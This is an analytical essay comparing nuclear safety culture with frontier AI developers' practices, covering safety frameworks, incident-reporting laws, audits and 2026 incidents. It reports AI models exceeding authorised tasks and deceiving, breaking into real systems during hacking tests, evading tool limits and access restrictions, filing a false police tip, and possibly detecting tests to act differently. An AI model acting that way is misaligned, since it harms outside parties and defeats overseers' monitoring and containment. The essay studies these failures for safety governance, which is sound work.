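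Each party could also predict the others' answers. In *Regulating nuclear safety through safety culture*, Bernard (2021) proposes that regulators assess how well an organisation's subcultures understand each other. The same idea would work across organisations. An operator that wrongly expects residents to demand an immediate shutdown may never ask what they would accept.

Choosing the respondents would be harder than writing the questions, because civil society has no equivalent of an operator's staff list. Researchers would need to include campaigners who refuse to attend joint workshops.

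Answers about a hypothetical case cannot show whether the three parties agree in how they act, so researchers would also need to test behaviour. Bernard similarly wants regulators to compare an organisation's principles with its practices. If all three parties say that safety information should be public, a researcher could ask each for an unflattering document about itself and record who replies and how quickly.

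The most informative evidence would come from choices that require a sacrifice, from campaigners as well as from operators and regulators. A campaign group, for example, may lose supporters if it admits that a danger is smaller than it had said. Researchers could ask people what they would do in such a situation and later compare their answers with what they did. A single site may face only a few of these decisions in a decade, so the study would have to cover many sites for years.

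## Comparisons between industries: do the conditions for transfer hold in AI development?

Researchers can compare a nuclear plant's survey scores with decades of operating records. Frontier AI companies have no such records, so the case for giving them a nuclear-style safety culture depends on how closely they resemble nuclear operators. In autumn 2026, several well-placed people argued that the two are similar enough.

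### The case for borrowing

David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. He mainly objected that OpenAI learns by trial and error, releasing a product and improving the safeguards when problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable.

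Robinson wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. Robinson's experience makes him a good source on how OpenAI works, but it is not evidence of whether nuclear methods would succeed there.

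Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, made a similar appeal at a summit in Dublin on 14 October. He also wanted to balance regulation against the opportunities AI offers, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). He called the year's hacking incidents involving AI "early warning shots" and thought bigger ones could follow within a year or two if security did not catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). In July he had proposed a standards body for the industry, as Deutscher reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).

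Bhardwaj's opinion piece of 24 October, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues for self-regulation. AI firms are hostages of one another, much as Rees said of American utilities after Three Mile Island. If one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential but thinks the companies could act sooner.

Robinson would mainly borrow the engineering habits of a nuclear operator, Hassabis an outside body to set standards, and Bhardwaj the pressure that operators put on each other. A company could adopt the engineering habits on its own, but the other two proposals need its competitors' co-operation.

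### The case against

David Manheim thinks safety culture will be critical for AI, but gives several reasons it may not develop. A group usually has to agree about the risks before it can build a safety culture, and AI developers do not agree. People also take more care when a mistake would hurt them, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on someone else. AI developers took many of their norms from universities, where few researchers worry about harm from their own work, and from start-ups, which prize speed. Developers also tend not to hire for an interest in safety, and a culture is hard to change once it has formed.

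Even people who want to apply lessons from nuclear power to AI disagree about the risks. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from Chernobyl, Fukushima and Challenger, but they reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, which they regard as a distraction from the harm that deployed systems already do. Robinson fears such a disaster and would borrow from the same industries to prevent it.

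A more basic objection is that the practices of reliable organisations do not suit a science that is still being discovered. A pilot lands the same aircraft hundreds of times and soon learns of any mistake. Researchers who train a new kind of model are doing something for the first time, so a checklist may cover the wrong things. If it does, staff find they can skip steps without visible harm and get used to breaking rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about NASA, called this process the "normalization of deviance".

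This objection applies more to technical checklists than to the rest of safety culture. Kroll and colleagues point out that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers intended. Common preconditions include constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news". In the 1980s a hospital radiation machine called the Therac-25 killed and injured several patients, partly because people were so confident in its design that they discounted the early incidents. A company can find out whether its staff are afraid to report a problem without having a theory of how neural networks learn.

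But Kroll and colleagues also criticise safety rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk, and note that people can end up doing risk management for its own sake. A safety culture programme could easily become such a ritual. Managers who treat culture as just another tool might count training sessions without checking whether the programme has led anyone to delay a launch.

The safety case has already moved from nuclear power to AI, but only in part. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to it in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares published proposals for AI safety cases with established practice. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case early in development, use it to change the design, and keep it up to date until the system retires. Most of the AI proposals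 instead argue, after training, that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem.

Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because test flights did not crash. They fear that AI developers could end up with "paper safety", a document that approves what the company already meant to do. Their evidence comes mainly from research papers, so a company's private practice could be better or worse.

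### What earlier comparisons found

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) systematically reviews 43 English-language works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance. Hatz selected them after searching two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web, and following up references in the works found. They fall into four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last is mainly about how to run a dangerous facility safely, and much of the rest concerns bombs, arms races and treaties.

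Critics of the nuclear analogy say that AI is a general-purpose technology, is hard to detect, and is largely in private hands. Hatz replies that much of the analogy's value does not depend on close similarity. It gives people a vocabulary for strategic problems and cautionary examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. On this view, it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

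That is a reasonable defence of studying the analogy, but Robinson and Bhardwaj need a stronger argument because they want companies to adopt the methods. The 43 works also cannot show how most experts judge the comparison, because Hatz left out works that made no recommendation for AI and may therefore have excluded some sceptics.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied a question closer to Bhardwaj's. They examined industry-led safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, incident statistics and case histories. They drew four lessons from each industry and made five recommendations for AI industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators. They concluded that voluntary schemes can play an important part because they use the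 companies' own expertise and resources.

The choice of industries makes that conclusion more likely. Aviation and nuclear power are the best-known successes of voluntary safety work, and both were overseen by a regulator with real power. Including the American utilities' voluntary plan for coal ash, which ended in a burst dam, would have made the comparison less encouraging.

### Knowledge of the system

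Reactor designers can list most of the ways a core might overheat because they understand the physics. The list can still contain an important error, such as the underestimated height of the tsunami at Fukushima. AI developers can name hazards too, including two that Feakins and colleagues work through: a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and one that only appears to share its developers' aims. But developers cannot trace the causes of such behaviour nearly as confidently as reactor engineers can trace the causes of overheating. In Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Robinson complains that the industry has not even defined "alignment", its word for making AI respect human values. Better management cannot close this gap in understanding without more research.

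AI systems also change faster than reactors. A reactor keeps much the same design for decades, while Robinson's 12 launch reports in three and a half years average one every three and a half months. Evidence about one model may not apply to the next. A company can at least keep its procedures stable, including who may approve a launch, what a model can access during a test and how staff report an incident. It could also slow the pace of change by releasing models less often.

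Nuclear operators have had few serious accidents, but they have records of thousands of smaller events involving pumps, valves and people whose jobs will be much the same next year. AI companies could build similar records from the incidents of 2026 if they reported them fully. A shared reporting system, like the one US airlines use, would close the reporting gap fairly quickly. Prediction would take longer to improve, because a failure rate measured on one model soon goes out of date.

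### Power to stop, and who pays

The American nuclear regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in 1987. AI companies in the United States have not needed a licence comparable to a nuclear plant's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, but had improvised regulation twice that summer because of fears about cyberattacks.

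Some companies have proposed more formal controls. Anthropic suggested a testing regime modelled on aviation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute directs its detailed criticism at a separate OpenAI proposal, which it says depends on measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors that mostly do not exist yet. A government could pass a licensing law before these were ready, but its inspectors would have few standards to apply. Even under a good law, regulators could not recall a model that people had already downloaded to their own computers.

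A nuclear meltdown destroys the operator's plant and endangers its staff, whereas an AI developer still has a working model after an incident, and much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. Bhardwaj mentions, for example, an AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. Liability law and compulsory insurance could shift more of the loss to developers, but insurers need a rough estimate of the accident rate to set premiums. Liability also deters a company less when the damage could exceed its assets, because it cannot pay more than it owns.

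Residents near a French nuclear site could turn to publicly funded experts or to neighbours who had worked there. In AI, the companies hold the internal records and much of the expertise, so outsiders depend on invitations and on people who leave, such as Robinson. Axios reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. A law with funding could give outsiders a right to conduct that scrutiny, which makes this gap in access easier to close than most.

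But a right of access for technical testers does not give civil society a say. A law can give a nuclear plant's neighbours seats on a commission or let their council refuse a site. The people an AI model might harm could live anywhere, so someone has to decide who represents them. That choice can leave out opponents, as when the Slovenian list of "key" stakeholders included none of the local opposition groups.

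### Linked fortunes and an INPO for AI

After Fukushima, Japan halted its plans for new reactors and Germany went on to close all 17 of its existing reactors, according to the American think tank CNAS (2025). German operators had done nothing to cause the accident. Fear of such shared losses had already led American utilities to accept inspection by their own institute, INPO.

AI companies' fortunes may be less closely linked than those of nuclear utilities. If the public blamed AI in general for a disaster, or a government restricted every model, all the companies would suffer. If people blamed one careless company, its competitors might gain customers, especially those that advertise themselves as safer. Bhardwaj's argument depends on shared harm being likely enough for the companies to fear it before it happens, whereas the American nuclear utilities founded INPO only after the Three Mile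 Island accident.

Even in nuclear power, new companies do not always feel that an accident at another company would hurt them. Futurism, citing E&E News, says that several young reactor companies are avoiding requests to join INPO. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* calls INPO's process highly intrusive, and quotes a consultant who says it goes well beyond what the regulator does. A start-up with no reactor in operation has less to lose from another company's accident and may see mainly the burden of joining. An AI institute would face many such companies, and some of the most important would be foreign. Hatz cites work by Ding on American nuclear safety co-operation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

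An AI institute would also need a way to enforce its judgements. INPO had the backing of an insurer that charged safer plants less and a regulator that could shut down unsafe ones. Large customers might help enforce an AI institute's judgements by refusing to buy from companies with poor grades, but they couldn't do this if the institute kept its grades private, as INPO does.

Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, suspects that the large companies would like to stop competing with each other, and that talk of danger from superintelligence gives the government a reason to exempt them from antitrust law. This objection to co-operation is serious if a safety body sets release dates or decides who may enter the market, but much weaker if members only share incident reports and inspect each other's security. Airlines in the United States compete but still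 choose safety measures together, with the regulator and the unions taking part. An AI body could follow that model more safely than INPO's private one, because outsiders could check what the companies were agreeing to.

### Weighing options without an accident frequency

The engineers' estimate of how often the solvent tank would explode might be wrong by a factor of three, but an estimate of how often an AI accident would happen could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

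Suppose a safeguard would prevent an AI accident that could kill 1,000 people, and the model will be in use for two years. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, a yearly accident chance of 1 in 100 would justify spending £400 million on the safeguard, while a chance of 1 in a million would justify £40,000. Honest experts could hold either estimate, and no accident record exists that could settle the disagreement.

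The formula has a different problem with the worst outcomes, because it can justify heavy spending on risks that nobody could distinguish from zero. Robinson's essay echoes warnings that AI could conceivably wipe out humanity. For 8 billion deaths, the same calculation would justify spending £160 million a year to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. HSE asks British operators to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, so the parties would argue about what is foreseeable.

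One way round this is to calculate how likely the accident would have to be for the safeguard to be worth its cost. If the safeguard in the first example costs £20 million, the break-even probability is 1 in 2,000 a year. The developer does not then need to know the true probability, only to show that it is below this figure. If the developer can't show this, it installs the safeguard. This places the burden of proof where advocates of precaution want it, and cost still matters, because a more expensive safeguard has a higher break-even probability. It also draws attention to the assumption of 1,000 deaths, which may be just as hard to defend.

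An AI developer could also borrow the cautious assumptions that nuclear designers use for the first levels of protection. It could assume that a model will misuse any access it has, and ask whether the remaining protections would be enough. Another option is to set fixed thresholds that require certain protections once a model shows a certain ability. These have the same weakness as fixed radiation limits, because a company just below the threshold has little reason to do more. HSE relies most on good practice, but this is less help in AI because so little of it has been proven over time.

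An AI company comparing safeguards should also consider a later launch, which may be the safest choice. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Sagan made a similar argument about redundancy.

### Layers that may fail together

An AI developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, test it before release, limit the systems it can reach, and use a second model to monitor it. These layers provide defence in depth only if they fail for different reasons. In 2025, the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways such techniques can fail. They argued that combining the techniques would add no protection if they all failed under the same conditions.

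Robinson describes a possible shared cause of failure. Models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently once people are using them. Developers use test results to judge whether their training worked and how closely to monitor the model, so one misleading result could weaken several protections. A model used to monitor another might also overlook the same things as that model if both learned from similar data.

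If testing missed one dangerous model in ten, and half of those could also evade the monitor, one dangerous model in 20 would get past both, however well the monitor worked on other models.

Kroll and colleagues warn against multiplying small failure probabilities, especially those supplied by a component's manufacturer, because the result gives a false sense of control. They also criticise the "Swiss cheese" picture of safety, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of protection line up by chance. This picture treats failures as random, but failures in AI are often less random than those in a power station, because a hostile user can search for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

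The organisation itself may be the most important common cause of failure. A fixed launch date can shorten the tests, hurry the reviewers and leave the monitoring unfinished. Robinson's complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" therefore applies to every layer of safeguards, and another technical safeguard prepared under the same deadline would not resolve it.

Developers can make the layers more independent by having them rely on different things. Limits on what a model can access do not depend on whether it shares human values, although these limits can also fail, as they did in the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their controlled environments. Outside testers help more if they use their own methods and do not depend on the company for their next contract. Like Dung and Mai, a developer can also check safeguards against a list of possible failures, looking for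 any failure that would defeat them all. This does not require knowing how often accidents happen, so a developer could start before the science is settled.

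## Records of AI company practice: which principles are applied

Frontier AI companies endorse several of the principles that nuclear operators use. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they look for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. These documents are good evidence that the companies endorse the principles, but evidence that they apply them is harder to find, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

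### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. For each score, they quoted the passage it was based on and explained their reasoning.

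Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis of risks | 17% | 39% |
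| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies have the least excuse because the measures require no new science. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

Optimisation and defence in depth are hard to find in the frameworks. Optimisation requires some idea of how much risk is acceptable, and every company scored below 25% on defining this. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so one could release a slightly riskier model because rival models already allow much the same misuse, and a rival could then use that release to justify its own. Each release would add little risk and break no rule, but the total would keep rising. On defence in depth, the frameworks describe protections against theft and misuse, but for loss of control over a model most offer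 only research plans.

A company may score low without being careless. AI risk management is young, and Stelling and colleagues took their benchmark from an earlier paper led by one of their co-authors, so another group might have chosen different criteria or weights. They scored whether a company had stated a commitment, not how well it would work, and they warn that companies may do more or less than they have written down.

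That limit matters most for risk culture, one of six parts of the governance score. A company could earn points for publishing a promise to welcome dissent even if its staff are afraid of their managers, and it would earn none for excellent habits that its framework doesn't mention.

The wording also makes it hard to test whether people interpret a framework the same way. Most companies say that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is unclear who makes the final decision. Two directors could sign the same framework and still disagree about whether a particular test result should stop a launch.

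### What the law adds

European and American laws now refer to these frameworks. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, and giving the AI Office a framework that meets the code's requirements. The AI Office has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

Under the code, companies should promote a "healthy risk culture". Leaders should explain the framework to staff, staff should be able to challenge decisions about serious risks, and incentives should discourage excessive risk-taking. The code also lists signs of a healthy culture, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, or records showing that staff use the internal reporting channels and that managers act on the reports. Checking for these signs is much closer to how Britain's nuclear regulator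 assesses culture than giving a score based on a published framework. But the company gathers the evidence itself, and the code does not require it to publish the survey results.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to report serious incidents to the state. American politicians are still arguing over whether a federal law should override such state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he often criticizes the company.

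The deadlines are longer than those that the NRC has long set for American reactors:

| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Declared emergency | 1 hour |
| NRC | Unplanned automatic shutdown | 4 hours |
| NRC | Serious damage to a main safety barrier | 8 hours |
| California | Critical incident with imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical incident | 15 days |
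| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm | 15 days |

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. A reactor operator must report an automatic shutdown even if the protection worked and nobody was hurt. In California, an incident is critical mainly if someone is injured or killed, if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if a model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Unlike the NRC, which hears about near misses, California will therefore mostly hear about events after the harm has occurred.

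California also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so others must rely on more general laws. New York's act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so employees there rely on the state's existing labour law.

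California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty makes some voluntary commitments binding, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, because a promise to consider pausing "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to pause when a model passes a stated test score.

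### Auditors, ratings and staff surveys

An auditor with access to a company could find out whether its staff follow the framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly examine particular systems. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and assess the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

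Auditors would periodically assess safety culture in depth, because it changes more slowly than software. Major releases and serious incidents would prompt extra reviews, and automated checks would run continuously. The auditors could interview staff, read records of how managers made decisions, and see how the company divides its computing power. That division would be unusually good evidence of priorities, because managers can praise safety research without giving anything up, but giving it computing power leaves less for other work.

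Some of the difficulties also arise in nuclear power. An auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry, and look for other sources of payment. The public might see only a summary, while the full report goes to the board and sometimes to regulators. Some contributors work for organisations that sell testing or insurance and would benefit from more audits, but this does not weaken the argument that companies should not assess themselves.

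In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies admit "embedded evaluators" with access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since started working with some. These evaluators resemble the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors and, like them, may come to share the assumptions of the people they work with.

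Outside ratings cover more companies but in less depth. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades companies in its AI Safety Index, and in December 2025 its highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI. The index covers more than written frameworks, but it depends largely on what companies publish or choose to tell the graders, so a secretive company may get a low grade for its secrecy rather than for poor safety.

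No frontier AI company appears to have published a survey of its own staff's views on safety. Such a survey would have the usual weaknesses of questionnaires, but investigators could follow up on a low score for willingness to report errors. Accounts from former employees such as Robinson are no substitute, because people who leave over safety are not a random sample of staff.

### Two models that waited

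The best public evidence that AI companies act on agreed safety principles is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

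OpenAI appears to have made a real sacrifice by giving up a planned launch in a fierce race. The decision also suggests that the company's tests can stop a launch, which Robinson's account of its culture might cast doubt on. But a model that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might also have withheld it. OpenAI's principles would face a harder test if a model served customers very well but endangered everyone else.

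Anthropic delayed pretraining a new model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage of Amodei's essay about the decision. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision, and calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

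The delay's effect on safety is probably much smaller than its commercial cost. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

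Anthropic is also trying out a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If the rule stayed in place throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the forecasters expect it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians of very wide ranges, but they suggest that the rule with the less obvious burden could do more for safety than the 14-day wait. The forecasters also doubt that Anthropic's whole approach is sufficient. They would pause AI research and development and seek an international agreement, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

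The two estimates do not conflict, because the six weeks show how much Anthropic was willing to give up, which is evidence about its culture, while the two or three days show how much the public gained. An organisation can make an honest sacrifice for a measure that achieves little, which is one reason to make an ALARP comparison first.

How much Anthropic gave up by delaying is open to question. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had objected to Amodei's first essay on the grounds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that slow everyone down. The objection is weaker against a delay that Anthropic imposed only on itself, because that gives its rivals a chance to catch up.

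Safety also helps Anthropic recruit. Amodei asks people who accept a job there to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and says those companies usually then become much more interested in the practice. American nuclear executives also put pressure on each other, but by exposing bad plants. Amodei's method could spread good habits quickly, but Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they fit in, which would mislead rival companies about its importance.

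Neither episode shows how often the companies make the opposite choice. Suppose a company has serious doubts about six models, releases five and holds back one. If it announces only the delay, outsiders will see only the careful decision. As with British nuclear regulation, only the full record of decisions would show the pattern. Two announcements are also too little evidence to test Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

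### Accidents during testing

The companies' reports on their own accidents are more informative because they describe how particular protections failed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four such cases.

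The same outside partner built all four tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. They were also running without the safeguards that normally limit hacking, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic had removed one protection on purpose and was relying on isolation. A single mistake could defeat that isolation in every test the partner had built, which is the kind of common-cause failure that nuclear engineers look for.

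Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which the company discovered only in August, while collecting material for the independent evaluator METR. METR's involvement therefore improved the investigation before METR had read the transcripts, as INSAG expected outside scrutiny to do.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. A search of that size is better evidence than a few chosen examples, because readers can see roughly how much the company checked. But the search still relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, and it may share their blind spots.

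The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body whose closest nuclear equivalent is a technical safety organisation, made a related mistake. It tested Claude Mythos 5 with the hacking safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

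The company and the institute had the same dangerous arrangement, one by accident and the other by choice. Both had apparently relied too much on a model to stay within its task. The institute reported the incident on 4 August, and each published its own analysis in October, so readers could compare the two accounts.

The changes that followed give some evidence of defence in depth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The suspension is the stronger protection because it does not rely on a program to judge what a model is trying to do, but Anthropic had to accept less realistic tests.

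OpenAI had a similar accident in July, when its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This admission is more credible than a statement that safety comes first, because OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from it.

### Eighty-one days in Philadelphia

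Accidents also happened outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

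On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam, but the police objected that such cases involve real victims and grieving families, and called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives 7 October as the date Anthropic told the police, 81 days after the tip was sent.

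American reactor operators have between one and eight hours to make an urgent report. Holding Anthropic to that deadline would be somewhat unfair, because it applies to events that could threaten a reactor, and a tip that ended up in a spam folder threatened very little. For less urgent events, operators generally have 60 days from discovery to send a written report. Anthropic took 81 days in total, but some of those may have passed before it discovered the tip. The delay would point to weak monitoring if Anthropic was slow to find the tip, or to a culture that puts the company's reputation ahead of the people affected if it was slow to report the tip after finding it.

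The AI rules would probably not have required Anthropic to disclose the tip. Nobody was hurt and no catastrophe became more likely, so it does not look like a critical incident under California's law. Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, which counts in its favour, and was also free to choose when.

The case also shows why a company should not be the only judge of its own accidents. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names readers cannot check whether the other organisations would agree that the impact was minimal. The affected party in Philadelphia spoke publicly and took the matter more seriously than the company did.

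### The dispute over code-breaking research

In all these cases a company decided first and told outsiders afterwards. But in late 2026, companies, government and an independent expert argued about a danger before any harm had occurred. Anthropic and OpenAI had been testing how well unreleased models could break encryption, which protects banking, messages and much else on the internet. Both companies found mathematical weaknesses in encryption systems now in use.

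*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the government that progress was faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government then asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes, wanted any further work limited to a small team that would co-ordinate with it.

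On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to newer encryption. Three days later the two companies issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, they had restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. They also moved the replacement of their own vulnerable encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. They announced no pause and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

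For support they cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) by Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Goldwasser accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, but argues against slowing the research, because cryptographers trust a code when many people have tried and failed to break it, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in confidence in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

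Whether to continue the research depends on whether it prevents more danger than it creates. Suppose another year of secret research has a 2% chance of ending in theft, but lowers by five percentage points the chance that a hostile state finds the same weakness before defenders have replaced the old codes. The research is then worth continuing. But if the NSA's warning has already persuaded most defenders to hurry, further research might lower that chance by only one percentage point, and a pause would be safer. These figures are invented, but they show that the NSA could have been right to ask for this pause even if Goldwasser is right about research in general. Better protection against theft at the companies would make the research safer to continue.

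Anthropic's earlier conduct suggests that it considers whether people are exposed when deciding what to publish. In July it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed new digital signature method, and another on a weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing in these cases and withholding its methods when many people were exposed is a sensible reading of responsible disclosure.

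By early December the parties all said they supported careful disclosure and a faster move to new encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the government co-ordinated their statements to calm the public. The government and the companies seem to have interpreted caution differently, though. The government reportedly thought it included stopping the work, while the companies described the work in their statement as part of the defence. Outsiders can check in 2027 whether the companies met their earlier deadline for replacing their own codes.

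The people who rely on the codes had no visible part in these decisions. Some secrecy was unavoidable, because publishing a weakness in encryption might help attackers, whereas a residents' committee can study a reactor's design without helping anyone to attack it. VandeHei also reports that the government has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. Such a regime may well prevent harm, but unless the public knows which models it stopped and why, outsiders cannot tell whether it applies the same standard to every company.

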